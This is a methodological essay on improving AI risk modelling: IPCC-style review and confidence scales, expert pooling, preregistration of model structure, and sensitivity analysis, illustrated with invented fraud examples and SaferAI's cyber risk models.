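The best-known failure was a claim in the 2007 chapter on Asia that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The next sentence predicted that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, and cited a report from the campaign group WWF.

None of the six experts who reviewed this section in the first draft criticised it. In the second round, David Saltz, an ecologist, pointed out that the glaciers couldn't both vanish and still cover 100,000 square kilometres. The writing team noted, "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler, a climate scientist, cited measurements suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The team noted that it couldn't get the papers and would consider them for the final version. India's government called a related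 statement in the summary drastic and asked for a reference or a deletion. The team cut back the summary but left the claim in the chapter.

The reviewers had found the problem, but the authors and review editors failed to act on it. The InterAcademy Council could establish this only because the IPCC had published the comments and replies. Without them, an investigator would have seen only that thousands of comments had failed to prevent a mistake. The council urged review editors to use their authority more fully. It also pointed out that the people responsible for a report choose its review editors, so the check isn't truly independent.

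In *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*, Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2022) counted comments on all the impacts chapters of the Fourth and Fifth Assessments to see which parts reviewers comment on. On average, 35 percent of comments fell on the first quarter of a chapter and only 18 percent on the last. Specialised case studies sometimes got hardly any attention, but in one chapter on key risks, a page and a half on geoengineering drew 53 comments, when the average page drew ten. In every group of reviewers that the team could count separately, at least 80 percent came from developed countries.

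Palutikof and colleagues also classified the comments on four chapters. About 70 percent concerned the science, the references or the relevance to policy, and the rest concerned style or minor corrections. They conclude that the review is fit for purpose, but they did not examine the chapter authors' replies, which is where the glacier review failed. Four of them also helped write the 2010 guidance note, so their conclusion is not fully independent.

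### Inconsistent use and misread words

In the Fourth Assessment, each working group used the scales differently. The physical scientists relied mainly on likelihood and the impacts group on confidence, while the third group used only the ratings for evidence and agreement. The InterAcademy Council objected most to high confidence in vague statements. One such statement, rated "very high confidence", was that climate change would harm nearly all European regions in some way. It gave no date or amount of warming.

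Practice has since become more uniform. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which uses IPCC statements to test language models, cites a 2020 analysis by Scott Janzwood that found chapters and reports had broadly adopted the confidence scale. The same likelihood term can still stand for two kinds of number. Some come from classical confidence intervals, which describe how often a method would capture the true value over many samples. Others come from Bayesian statistics, which gives the probability that the true value lies in a range, given the data and a starting assumption.

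Readers also misinterpret the likelihood words. In experiments published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people interpreted the words very differently from one another, even with the table of probabilities in front of them. When given only words, readers tend to underestimate the probability of very probable events and overestimate that of very improbable ones. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that readers may interpret a word differently depending on how bad the outcome sounds. Printing the number next to the word helps and takes little effort.

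### Whether consensus understates risk

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal for a large machine learning conference to take on an IPCC-like role, observes that IPCC reports often prioritize quantified expected outcomes because authors can reach consensus on them. This leaves less room for unlikely disasters. Studies of expert judgment support this concern, finding that informal procedures often give extreme outcomes less weight than formal elicitation does. IPCC authors also leave most "very low confidence" findings out of the final reports.

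The IPCC can cite its own rules in reply. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report the extremes of a distribution. They also say authors should present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern, and should explain why they included them. Authors don't vote, and they can describe the competing views when they can't agree. In addition, the two errors described above exaggerated the danger, and a Dutch government agency found that the 2007 impacts summary focused more on harmful effects than the full report did.

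A few mistakes can't show which way the reports are biased overall. Both accounts can be true, because a report can include a vivid but mistaken claim about one region and still leave out a disaster that nobody can quantify. The criticism about omissions applies most strongly to AI risk models of catastrophes with no precedent, because those models are entirely about extreme outcomes.

### The International AI Safety Report

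The closest AI equivalent to an IPCC report is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second and latest edition. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a combined draft, as did a group of senior researchers and representatives of industry and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers.

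The review is much less open than the IPCC's. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first edition. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had the final decision on wording, and panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The procedures didn't provide for publishing comments or replies, and Bengio and colleagues don't mention any such provision in their account of the 2026 review. They name the reviewers and say that the writers considered feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate". An outsider therefore can't find out what OpenAI objected to, or whether the text changed as a result. One of the few public details is that Ireland objected to the treatment of human rights in early drafts and the writers dealt with the point in later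 ones, according to an interview in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*.

The shorter schedule justifies some of the difference. An IPCC assessment takes about six years, while the 2026 edition came out 13 months after the first and covered evidence published up to December 2025, two months before its release. Line-by-line negotiation among governments would have made it out of date by the time it was published, but publishing the comments afterwards wouldn't have delayed it.

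The executive summary expresses certainty in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and that by 2030 progress could plausibly stall, continue or accelerate. They give no probability or evidence rating for these statements, so a reader can't tell whether "likely" means 60 percent or 95 percent. They treat disagreement more clearly, for example by explaining what each camp of economists expects to happen to jobs. Each section also lists gaps in the evidence, and the edition adds forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios of future capabilities.

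Others have proposed something closer to the IPCC's scales. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a diagram for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. The diagram would show the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical confidence level side by side. The paper would count agreement as high only if the assessors had different incentives, which is stricter than the IPCC's rule and sensible where many of the experts work for the developer. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that evaluators replace a single figure, such as a 40 percent chance of a false answer, with a range, such as 25 to 50 percent, and describe how strong the knowledge behind it is.

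### Belief and plausibility

Jackson and colleagues find that most work on catastrophic AI risk leaves uncertainty implicit in its narrative. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), their co-author Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes that experts quantify this uncertainty by giving two figures, belief and plausibility, in addition to a probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. The gap between them is ignorance.

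In the last step of the invented fraud example, criminals move money out before anyone stops the transfer, and the estimate for that step was 0.25. Suppose the expert who gave that estimate knows how 40 percent of companies handle transfers. Of all companies, 10 percent would fail to stop the transfer and 30 percent would stop it. The expert knows nothing about the other 60 percent. Lohn writes this as a triplet, [0.1, 0.3, 0.6].

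Belief is 0.1 and plausibility is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Lohn calculates the probability from only the known cases, as 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. With the other inputs unchanged, the expected loss is $8 million a year using belief, $20 million using the probability, and $56 million using plausibility. For an expert who knew how every company handled transfers, with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], all three measures would give $20 million, so a table that listed only "0.25" would not distinguish the two experts.

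Lohn applies the same idea to the dispute about human extinction. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times as high. Both groups could still have the same belief, 0.0005. If the sceptics had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group had [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about how much evidence there is against it. The example shows only that the probabilities aren't enough to tell whether the groups' beliefs differ. Nobody asked the groups for their triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their beliefs did differ.

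The method also involves judgment calls. Lohn's formula leaves unknown cases out of the probability calculation. Splitting them evenly between the two outcomes is just as defensible, and would raise the fraud figure from 0.25 to 0.4 and the concerned group's figure from 0.25 to 0.4995.

Combining experts' judgments is harder still. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and another who is 20 percent certain. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8) = 0.32. If both instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. One standard method, Dempster's rule, discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a belief of 0.03 / 0.71 ≈ 0.042. Another, Yager's rule, counts the conflict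 as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

Both rules assume that the experts bring independent evidence. AI specialists have often read the same papers, and in that case Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that the several methods give different and sometimes strange results, and admits that experts have less practice estimating belief than probability. Plausibility is also easy to misuse, because someone who knows nothing about a catastrophe should give it a plausibility of 1, which would look alarming in a headline. The two extra questions are still worth asking, and a team can report the answers without combining them.

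### What a small team could adopt

A group with one AI risk model could take over most of the IPCC's record-keeping, starting with a short traceable account for each parameter. Here is an illustrative one for a guess in SaferAI's ransomware baseline:

> *Share of gangs that both encrypt and steal data: 40 percent, upper bound 70 percent. Limited evidence: sources are unclear, and the modelers took the most directly usable one. Agreement not rated: one outside specialist checked the baseline.*

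The rating for agreement needs the most care. SaferAI had a language model play five experts. Agreement among them would be little evidence of what security specialists think, so a team should not count it in the rating. SaferAI's human experts gave their first estimates before the discussion, as Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend. Publishing those first estimates next to the final ones would show how much the discussion changed the experts' estimates.

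The IPCC's rules would probably allow a confidence level for the headline figure but no likelihood term. When authors can defend only an order of magnitude, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them to explain its basis and to give a separate confidence rating for each assumption that strongly affects the result. "Around $100 million a year, low confidence" would suit the ransomware baseline better than SaferAI's figure of $102 million.

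A small team can also run a proper review. Two rounds with six or eight reviewers would produce perhaps a few hundred comments, and under the InterAcademy Council's system only the important ones need long replies. The team should assign parameters to particular reviewers, or most of the comments will be about the introduction. Someone outside the team should choose the review editor, who needs the power to delay publication until the authors have answered the serious objections. The team should publish the comments and replies with the risk model, after removing any details that would help an attacker.

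Line-by-line approval is the one part of the IPCC process to leave out of AI risk reviews. Governments gain a stake in the IPCC's conclusions by negotiating the summary, but the sessions last several days and often end with an all-night meeting, which favours large delegations and people with stamina. A company or ministry that negotiated the wording of a risk estimate this way would gain influence over the result without adding evidence.

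## Fixing the model's structure before estimating its numbers

By the time reviewers see a finished risk model, the modelers have seen its result, which may have influenced the choices under review. In the invented fraud example, suppose the analyst privately expects a loss of about $25 million a year and the first run gives $60 million. The analyst thinks this is too high, goes back through the inputs, narrows the range for the number of criminal groups, and drops an expert who seems to have misread a question. The total falls to $28 million and the analyst stops looking. If the first run had given $28 million, the analyst would have kept both the wide range and that expert.

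Modelers who look for errors only when a result surprises them introduce bias, even if each correction is sound. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths. Vaccaro (2026) explains in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that it can produce false findings even when researchers aren't consciously fishing for a result. Pre-specification is meant to prevent this. The modelers publish or time-stamp the model's structure and the rules of analysis before they see the estimates, so that readers can recognise any later change.

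### Three experts, three answers

An analyst can change an estimate substantially by choosing a different rule for pooling experts' answers into one figure. Suppose three experts estimate the overall chance that an attempted fraud succeeds at 1, 5 and 40 percent. The median is 5 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 15 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 6.6 percent. To calculate the last figure, the analyst multiplies the experts' odds of 1/99, 5/95 and 40/60 to get about 0.00035, takes the cube root to get 0.071, and converts back to a probability with 0.071 / 1.071.

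With 800 attempts a year and $500,000 per success, the expected losses are far apart:

| Pooling rule | Pooled chance | Expected loss per year | Pooled chance if the third expert had said 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | $20 million | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | $26 million | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic mean | 15.3% | $61 million | 28.7% |

There is a decent argument for each rule. The arithmetic mean is right if one of the three experts has the true figure and nobody knows which. The geometric mean of odds suits experts who are all estimating the same quantity and tend to be too high or too low by similar factors. The median protects the result from one careless expert. An analyst who has already seen all three losses can therefore defend whichever one looks most reasonable. If a regulator had set a limit of $30 million a year, that choice would decide whether the risk was acceptable.

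In the earlier example, the PERT and triangular distributions gave averages of 250 and 300 criminal groups, while the single best guess was 200. Combining these three options with the three pooling rules produces nine expected losses between $20 million and $92 million, all from the same expert answers.

Murray and colleagues took the arithmetic mean of their simulated experts' answers. With human experts, they drew one expert at random. For a single probability, the two methods have the same average, which would be 15.3 percent here.

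### What a registered plan contains

A pre-specified risk model leaves the values blank and fixes nearly everything else. A plan for the fraud example might look like this:

| Choice | Registered entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Victims' direct losses in dollars; report the mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles |
| Period | Calendar year 2027 |
| Scenarios | Criminal groups that break into a company's network; no fraud by employees |
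| Steps and how they combine | Get in, reach the payment system, move the money; all three must succeed, so multiply |
| Dependence | Experts estimate each step given success at the earlier ones |
| Distributions | Beta for probabilities, PERT for counts and dollars |
| Experts | Nine, chosen by lot from a list of 30 that an outsider compiles; exclude anyone who skips over a quarter of the questions |
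| Pooling | Arithmetic mean of second-round answers, with the other two rules reported beside it |
| Deviations | A dated log giving the reason for each change and the result under the original rule |

The entry for experts needs as much care as the one for pooling, because if the analyst invites a fourth expert who also says 40 percent, the median rises from 5 to 22.5 percent.

Registration is easy. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) points to two existing services, OSF and AsPredicted, that issue a time-stamped document which researchers can keep private until they are ready to release it. The private option suits a risk model whose steps would help an attacker. Publishing the spreadsheet afterwards is also worthwhile. It lets anyone reproduce the total but, as Vaccaro argues about open-source code, doesn't show the versions that the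 researcher tried and abandoned.

A stronger version has two stages and borrows from the Registered Report, a format in which scientific journals peer-review a study and decide whether to publish it before there are results. In the first stage, the modelers would submit their scenarios, the exact wording of their questions to experts, and working code with placeholder numbers. Reviewers would look for missing attack routes and for questions that two experts could read differently. They could also test the code, for instance by checking that the fraud example returns $400 million when every step's probability is set to 1. The team would then revise and time-stamp the plan, and whoever commissioned the work would promise to publish the result whatever it was.

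Experts would supply values only in the second stage. The reviewers would then check that the team had followed the plan and explained every departure from it. Because they had approved the structure without knowing the total, liking the result could not have made them more lenient.

Neither version helps much if the modelers can predict the answers. For example, someone who reuses the six premises of Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI already knows roughly what probability Carlsmith got by multiplying his estimates.

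### Evidence from psychology and economics

Most of the evidence comes from fields where people worry that researchers adjust an analysis until it supports their hypothesis. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44 percent of 71 Registered Reports and 96 percent of 152 ordinary psychology papers. Flexible analysis probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Journals accept a Registered Report before anyone knows the results, so negative results get published too, and researchers may choose the format for ideas they doubt.

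Parapsychology allows a cleaner comparison because most scientists believe telepathy and similar effects don't exist. If they're right, about 5 percent of tests should come out significant by chance. *Registered reports*, an analysis of early examples of the format in a parapsychology journal, found that 28.4 percent of tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4 percent in Registered Reports.

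Registration without prior review has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, leaving out Registered Reports. The average share of positive results was 69 percent in the preregistered studies and 68 percent in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 against 116) and more often justified their sample size with a calculation. These results can't be compared directly with those of Scheel and colleagues, because van den Akker and colleagues counted many more results per paper, and secondary results are less often positive.

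The amount of detail in a plan seems to explain part of the difference. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals, looking for p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until a result becomes statistically significant. They found no meaningful difference in p-hacking between trials with and without preregistration, but significantly less where the researchers had also written a complete analysis plan. Many preregistrations were too vague to constrain the researchers' analysis.

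For a risk model, this suggests that a note such as "we will pool the experts' estimates" would achieve very little, while a full plan that outsiders had reviewed might achieve a good deal. The evidence is indirect, though. Researchers in these studies chose whether to register, so those who did may already have been more careful. A risk estimate also has no equivalent of statistical significance to aim for, and a modeler may be tempted to push it up or down.

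### A trial with predictive models

The work by Hofman and colleagues is closer to risk modelling because it concerns prediction. They use social media data to show how much the definition of the outcome matters. A researcher can predict with nearly 100 percent accuracy whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, because hardly any do. A model that predicts the number of re-posts from the same data explains only about 35 percent of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

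The preregistration form has two parts. Before training a predictive model, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data and the measure of success. Before testing the model on held-back data, they record the final method and any changes to the first part. Six doctoral students tried the form in 90-minute sessions, using a survey of American teenagers to predict depression. The survey offered 12 possible outcome variables, and several students needed reminders to commit to their choices. One student later decided that a different way of filling in missing answers was better, but kept to the registered one.

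The interviews afterwards were less encouraging. When the students imagined getting a disappointing test result, three of the six described fixes that reused the test data, which would inflate the final accuracy figure. Two thought they should be able to keep updating the registration. The sample is too small for a meaningful percentage, but the trial suggests that filling in a form doesn't by itself teach people why the order matters.

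### Registering work that uses language models

Using a language model to simulate experts adds further choices to the analysis. When SaferAI did this, it had to choose the wording of the prompts, the invented professional profiles and the AI model. A new round of human elicitation takes weeks, but another round with a language model takes little effort, and the team can run it without anyone outside knowing.

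Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The test measured how far the choice of AI model, prompt, question and other settings can move a result. Across 2,430 combinations of these settings, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three AI models that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check.

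Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cost no longer discourages anyone from searching for a good result. This is a reply to some economists who have argued that preregistering such experiments is pointless. The proposed template asks for the exact version of the AI model, the full text of every prompt, and a history of pilot tests, including how many prompts the researcher tried, though a dishonest researcher can still lie about that history.

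*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a check that relies less on honesty. Researchers settle their procedure on current AI models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist when they register, they can't tune their prompts to it beforehand.

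The team tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, AI models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day did about half the time. The team ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 AI models, and counted a run as a false finding if it overshot the truth by three percentage points or more. Rerunning the same setup on the next usable AI model eliminated 17 of 23 false findings in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second.

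Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven setups that had produced false findings on the previous AI model, only one did so again on Grok 4.20. Researchers who registered on random days during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for a qualifying model.

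Part of this success reflects a low bar for counting a result as a false finding. In the diet task, 27 percent of false findings recurred on the next AI model, but about 24 percent of all usable runs produced false findings. A setup that had misled once was hardly more likely than any other to mislead again, so most of these errors were probably due to chance, as expected with only 100 diary pairs. In the peer review task, 26 percent recurred against about 12 percent overall, so some prompts did carry a real bias from one AI model to the next. The protocol removes most of the advantage of searching for a lucky setup, but it doesn't correct a prompt that misleads every AI model in the same way.

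A team using simulated experts could adopt the protocol almost unchanged. It would register its prompts, profiles and pooling rule, then take its published estimates from the next AI model. The result would be harder to interpret than in the two test tasks, because nobody knows the true chance that a ransomware attack succeeds. If the new estimate differed from the old one, the reason might be that the newer AI model has more information about ransomware, so the team should publish both estimates.

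### How far AI risk modelers have gone

SaferAI's method already fixes most of the model's structure before estimating its numbers. Specialists reviewed the scenarios before the team asked experts about uplift.

This falls short of pre-specification in two ways. The specialists reviewed the steps together with the baseline figures, so they had seen half of the answer. Murray and colleagues also say they developed the method by building cyber risk models and refining it as they went. That is a sensible way to invent a method, but it means its rules and first results developed together. Some of those rules would be easy to register in advance next time, such as avoiding steps that an attack could succeed without and not dividing a step further once an expert can estimate it.

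Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions for uplift studies, which are experiments run with and without AI. They want this test because two methods can agree and both be wrong. They accept that it isn't always obvious how to turn a parameter into something an experiment can measure.

The registration also needs to state the sample size. Suppose a risk model implies that AI raises a novice's chance of completing a step from 50 to 65 percent. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 21 percentage points, so any result from a 6-point fall to a 36-point rise would be compatible with the prediction. With 400 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 7 points, and a finding of no difference would be strong evidence against the risk model.

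The methodology paper contains one forecast that is nearly ready to register. One of the risk models implies that once AI models reach near-perfect scores on BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both encrypt and steal data. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. A registered version would have to specify what score counts as near-perfect, how large a rise counts as substantial, whose attack counts to use and how long to wait.

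In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, also recommended comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of uplift studies before using those results as inputs to the model. They described designing experiments to test parts of a risk model as an underexplored research direction.

### When the structure turns out to be wrong

The main objection to registering a model's structure first is that modelers of a poorly understood risk learn what the structure should be by trying to estimate its numbers. An expert may look at the registered steps and say that criminals stopped working that way months ago. If the team keeps those steps anyway, it will publish a number it knows to be wrong. Jackson and colleagues note that structural choices are hard to revisit, and that attackers and defenders change their practices from month to month. Registration could make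 a bad structure even harder to abandon, because changing it would look like cheating.

Registration allows changes, provided that readers can see them. In their own study, van den Akker and colleagues had registered an analysis that included predictions of no effect. They later realised that this made the comparison unfair, so they removed those predictions, explained why, and reported the results both ways. The two results were practically the same. If a revised fraud model gave $60 million and the registered one gave $20 million, reporting both would show readers that the new structure had tripled the estimate and let them judge the reasons for it. A log of such changes would have been useful for AI 2027, whose modelers changed their equations after publication.

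Modelers can also plan for some revisions. Vaccaro recommends registering conditional rules, such as using harder questions if a pilot group gets more than 90 percent right. A risk modeler might commit to splitting any question on which two pilot experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Modelers can also register several structures and report the results of all of them. This fits the emerging view at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues that AI risk needs several models, and that comparing them shows which structural assumptions matter most.

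Registering a model's structure in advance doesn't work for a first attempt at a risk whose steps nobody can yet list, such as an AI system escaping human control. It would be more honest to label that attempt exploratory and register the second one. New information about an attack can be a good reason to add a step or change how two steps depend on each other, but it is hardly ever a reason to switch from a mean to a median or to replace the experts. So even when the steps are still provisional, the team can decide at the start which average to use and which experts to consult.

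How much else to fix in advance depends on what the estimate is for. Jackson and colleagues expect risk limits registered in advance to need simpler and more repeatable risk models than exploratory work does. A company that promises to withhold an AI model if the expected loss exceeds $30 million a year has to fix the pooling rule along with the limit. Otherwise, it could justify releasing the AI model by taking the median of the three experts' estimates above.

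## Sensitivity analysis of a model's inputs

A registered plan fixes a risk model's structure but leaves its input values open, and most of them have wide ranges. A Monte Carlo simulation turns those ranges into a distribution of results but doesn't show which inputs make it so wide. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is, from sensitivity analysis, which divides that uncertainty among the inputs. Many researchers confuse the two. A reviewer with time to challenge only two or three guesses needs sensitivity analysis to find the ones that contribute most to the uncertainty.

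### Moving one input at a time

The simplest method is to set every input to its best guess, move one of them to the bottom and then the top of its range, put it back, and go on to the next. Suppose the analyst in the invented fraud example, whose best guess is a loss of $20 million a year, gives the four inputs these ranges:

| Input | Low | Best guess | High | Loss if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
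| Criminal groups | 100 | 200 | 400 | $10–40 million |
| Attempts per group | 3 | 4 | 5 | $15–25 million |
| Chance of success | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | $8–40 million |
| Harm per success | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $2 million | $8–80 million |

Harm per success gives the widest swing when varied alone, from $8 million to $80 million. The full range of possible losses is wider, which a reader could easily miss. The loss is 100 × 3 × 0.02 × $0.2 million = $1.2 million if all four inputs are low, and 400 × 5 × 0.10 × $2 million = $400 million if all four are high.

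The test misses these results because the effect of each input depends on the others. Raising harm from $0.2 million to $2 million adds $10.8 million a year when there are 6 successes, $72 million when there are 40, and $360 million when there are 200. Adding up the separate effects doesn't recover the missed results either. The four increases total $105 million, which would put the maximum at $125 million. The four decreases total $39 million, which would put the minimum at minus $19 million.

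When a formula only multiplies its inputs, reviewers can compare them by dividing each input's highest value by its lowest. The result is 10 for harm, 5 for success, 4 for groups and 1.67 for attempts. Multiplied together, these give 333, the ratio of $400 million to $1.2 million. This method fails when a risk model includes alternative ways to reach the same outcome. In some of SaferAI's cyber attack steps, for instance, an attacker can succeed by any of several techniques, so improving one matters less if another already works nearly every time.

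Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how little a one-at-a-time test covers. The ranges of three inputs form a cube, and every point in the test lies inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube. Experts estimated ten inputs for SaferAI's ransomware scenario, and with ten inputs the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25 percent of the space.

Many of the combinations outside the sphere are unlikely if the fraud inputs vary independently, because all four will hardly ever be near their maximum together. But Jackson and colleagues point out that most current AI risk models assume independence, which can rarely be justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection, so several inputs could be high for the same reason. Checking ten parameters for such links is laborious because they form 45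 pairs.

### How common the weak method is

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers on sensitivity analysis to see how researchers test their models in practice. They took the 20 most-cited papers published between 2012 and 2017 in each of 19 fields, and had 280 left after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers. Researchers varied one input at a time in 34 percent of these papers and varied inputs together in 41 percent. The remaining 25 percent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. In 24 papers, researchers did only an uncertainty analysis.

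One-at-a-time testing is adequate for a linear model, in which changing an input has the same effect whatever the values of the other inputs. The reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one paper in ten. More than 70 percent of the papers in immunology and microbiology used the better methods, compared with about 10 percent in pharmacology and toxicology. In medicine and economics, researchers often ran a full Monte Carlo simulation and then ranked the inputs one at a time, although the simulation had already produced the data for a better ranking.

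Highly cited papers are presumably better than average, so ordinary practice may be worse. But the reviewers only classified methods and didn't recalculate any results, so their evidence doesn't fully support the word "false" in their title. Some papers that varied one input at a time may still have identified the right inputs. The reviewers also acknowledge that they are setting the standard themselves, as a group of concerned scholars without the backing of a professional body.

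They give several reasons why modelers keep changing one input at a time. The results are easy to interpret, since any change must come from that input. Modelers also trust their best guesses and don't like to stray far from them. Finally, changing many inputs at once is more likely to crash the software, which is annoying but useful because crashes expose programming errors.

### Measuring shares of the uncertainty

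Variance-based methods move all the inputs together. They start from the variance of the result, which is the average squared distance from its mean. The first-order Sobol index of an input is

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

where Y is the result and Xᵢ is the input. The analyst fixes the input at one value, averages the result over all values of the other inputs, and repeats this for every value the input could take. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance. It gives the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone found out the input's true value.

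When a model multiplies independent inputs together, each input's index can be computed on a calculator. Let cᵢ be an input's variance divided by the square of its mean. Its index is cᵢ / (∏(1 + cⱼ) − 1), where the product runs over all inputs. With PERT distributions over the fraud ranges, c is 0.190 for harm, 0.078 for success, 0.065 for groups and 0.009 for attempts, and the divisor is 0.378. Harm accounts for 50 percent of the variance, success for 21 percent, groups for 17 percent and attempts for 2 percent.

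The remaining 10 percent comes from combinations, such as high harm in a year with many successes. A second measure, the total-effect index, also counts every combination an input takes part in. It is the share of the variance that would remain if all the *other* inputs were known. The total effect is 58 percent for harm and 3 percent for attempts, so an analyst could fix attempts at 4 with almost no effect on the results.

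These shares can show that a model's headline measure has little effect on its output. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) scores how far companies are from making full use of AI and converts the gap into a dollar value. It is a business tool and does not estimate risk, but it is a rare AI example with published Sobol results. For the American bank Zions, the price that buyers pay relative to earnings accounted for 50 percent of the variance in the dollar value, and the share of potential gains that the bank would capture accounted for 44 percent. The gap score accounted for less than 1 percent.

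Variance has a weakness as a measure of uncertainty, which is that a few enormous losses can dominate it. Borgonovo's delta uses the whole distribution:

δᵢ = ½ × E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ) | dy ]

Here f(y) is the distribution of the result, and f(y | Xᵢ) is its distribution once the input Xᵢ is known. Delta is half the area between the two curves, averaged over the input's possible values. It is 0 if learning the input would not change the distribution of the result.

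A coarse calculation of delta can sort losses into three bands. Suppose 50 percent of simulation runs give a small loss, 30 percent a medium one and 20 percent a large one. In the half of the runs with lower harm per success, the split is 70, 25 and 5 percent. In the other half, it is 30, 35 and 35 percent. Either way, learning which half applies moves 20 percent of the probability into a different band, so delta is 0.2. Unlike Sobol shares, the deltas for several inputs don't have to add up to a fixed total.

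### Explaining the increase due to AI

An input can add a lot of uncertainty to a result even if AI does not affect that input. Suppose AI raises the number of criminal groups from 200 to 300 and the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10, while attempts per group and harm per successful attempt stay the same. The expected loss rises from $20 million to $60 million. Harm is still the largest source of uncertainty in both estimates, but it contributes nothing to the increase. An insurer who wants a firmer estimate should therefore study harm, while a defender who wants to counter AI should look at why attempts succeed more often.

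Dividing the $40 million increase between the two causes is less straightforward than it sounds. If the analyst changes the number of groups first, that adds $10 million, and the higher chance of success then adds $30 million. In the opposite order, each adds $20 million. Shapley attribution, which comes from the theory of how partners should share a joint profit, averages an input's contribution over every possible order:

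φᵢ = (1 / n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [ f(earlier inputs and i) − f(earlier inputs) ]

The model has n inputs, and f is its result when the listed inputs take their values with AI and the rest stay at baseline. The average contributions are $15 million for groups and $25 million for success.

Murray and colleagues apply this to the logarithm of the loss, which suits a formula that multiplies its inputs. The order then no longer matters, and each input's contribution is log(value with AI / baseline value). The number of groups rose by a factor of 1.5 and the chance of success doubled, so these inputs account for 37 and 63 percent of the increase in the logarithm, respectively.

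Murray and colleagues give negative scores to inputs that fall and scale all the scores so that their absolute sizes add up to 100 percent. This makes scenarios easy to compare but hides the size of the change. Each of the four inputs would score 25 percent whether AI raised them all by 1 percent or doubled them all.

### SaferAI's results

SaferAI measured both kinds of influence in its nine cyber risk models for four factors: the number of actors, the attempts per actor, each attack's chance of success (treated as a single factor) and the damage. For uncertainty, Murray and colleagues calculated Borgonovo's delta at three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and a hypothetical AI that can reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. The four factors contributed about equally. Knowing any one of them exactly would still leave most of the uncertainty, so no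 single factor is the clear one to research first.

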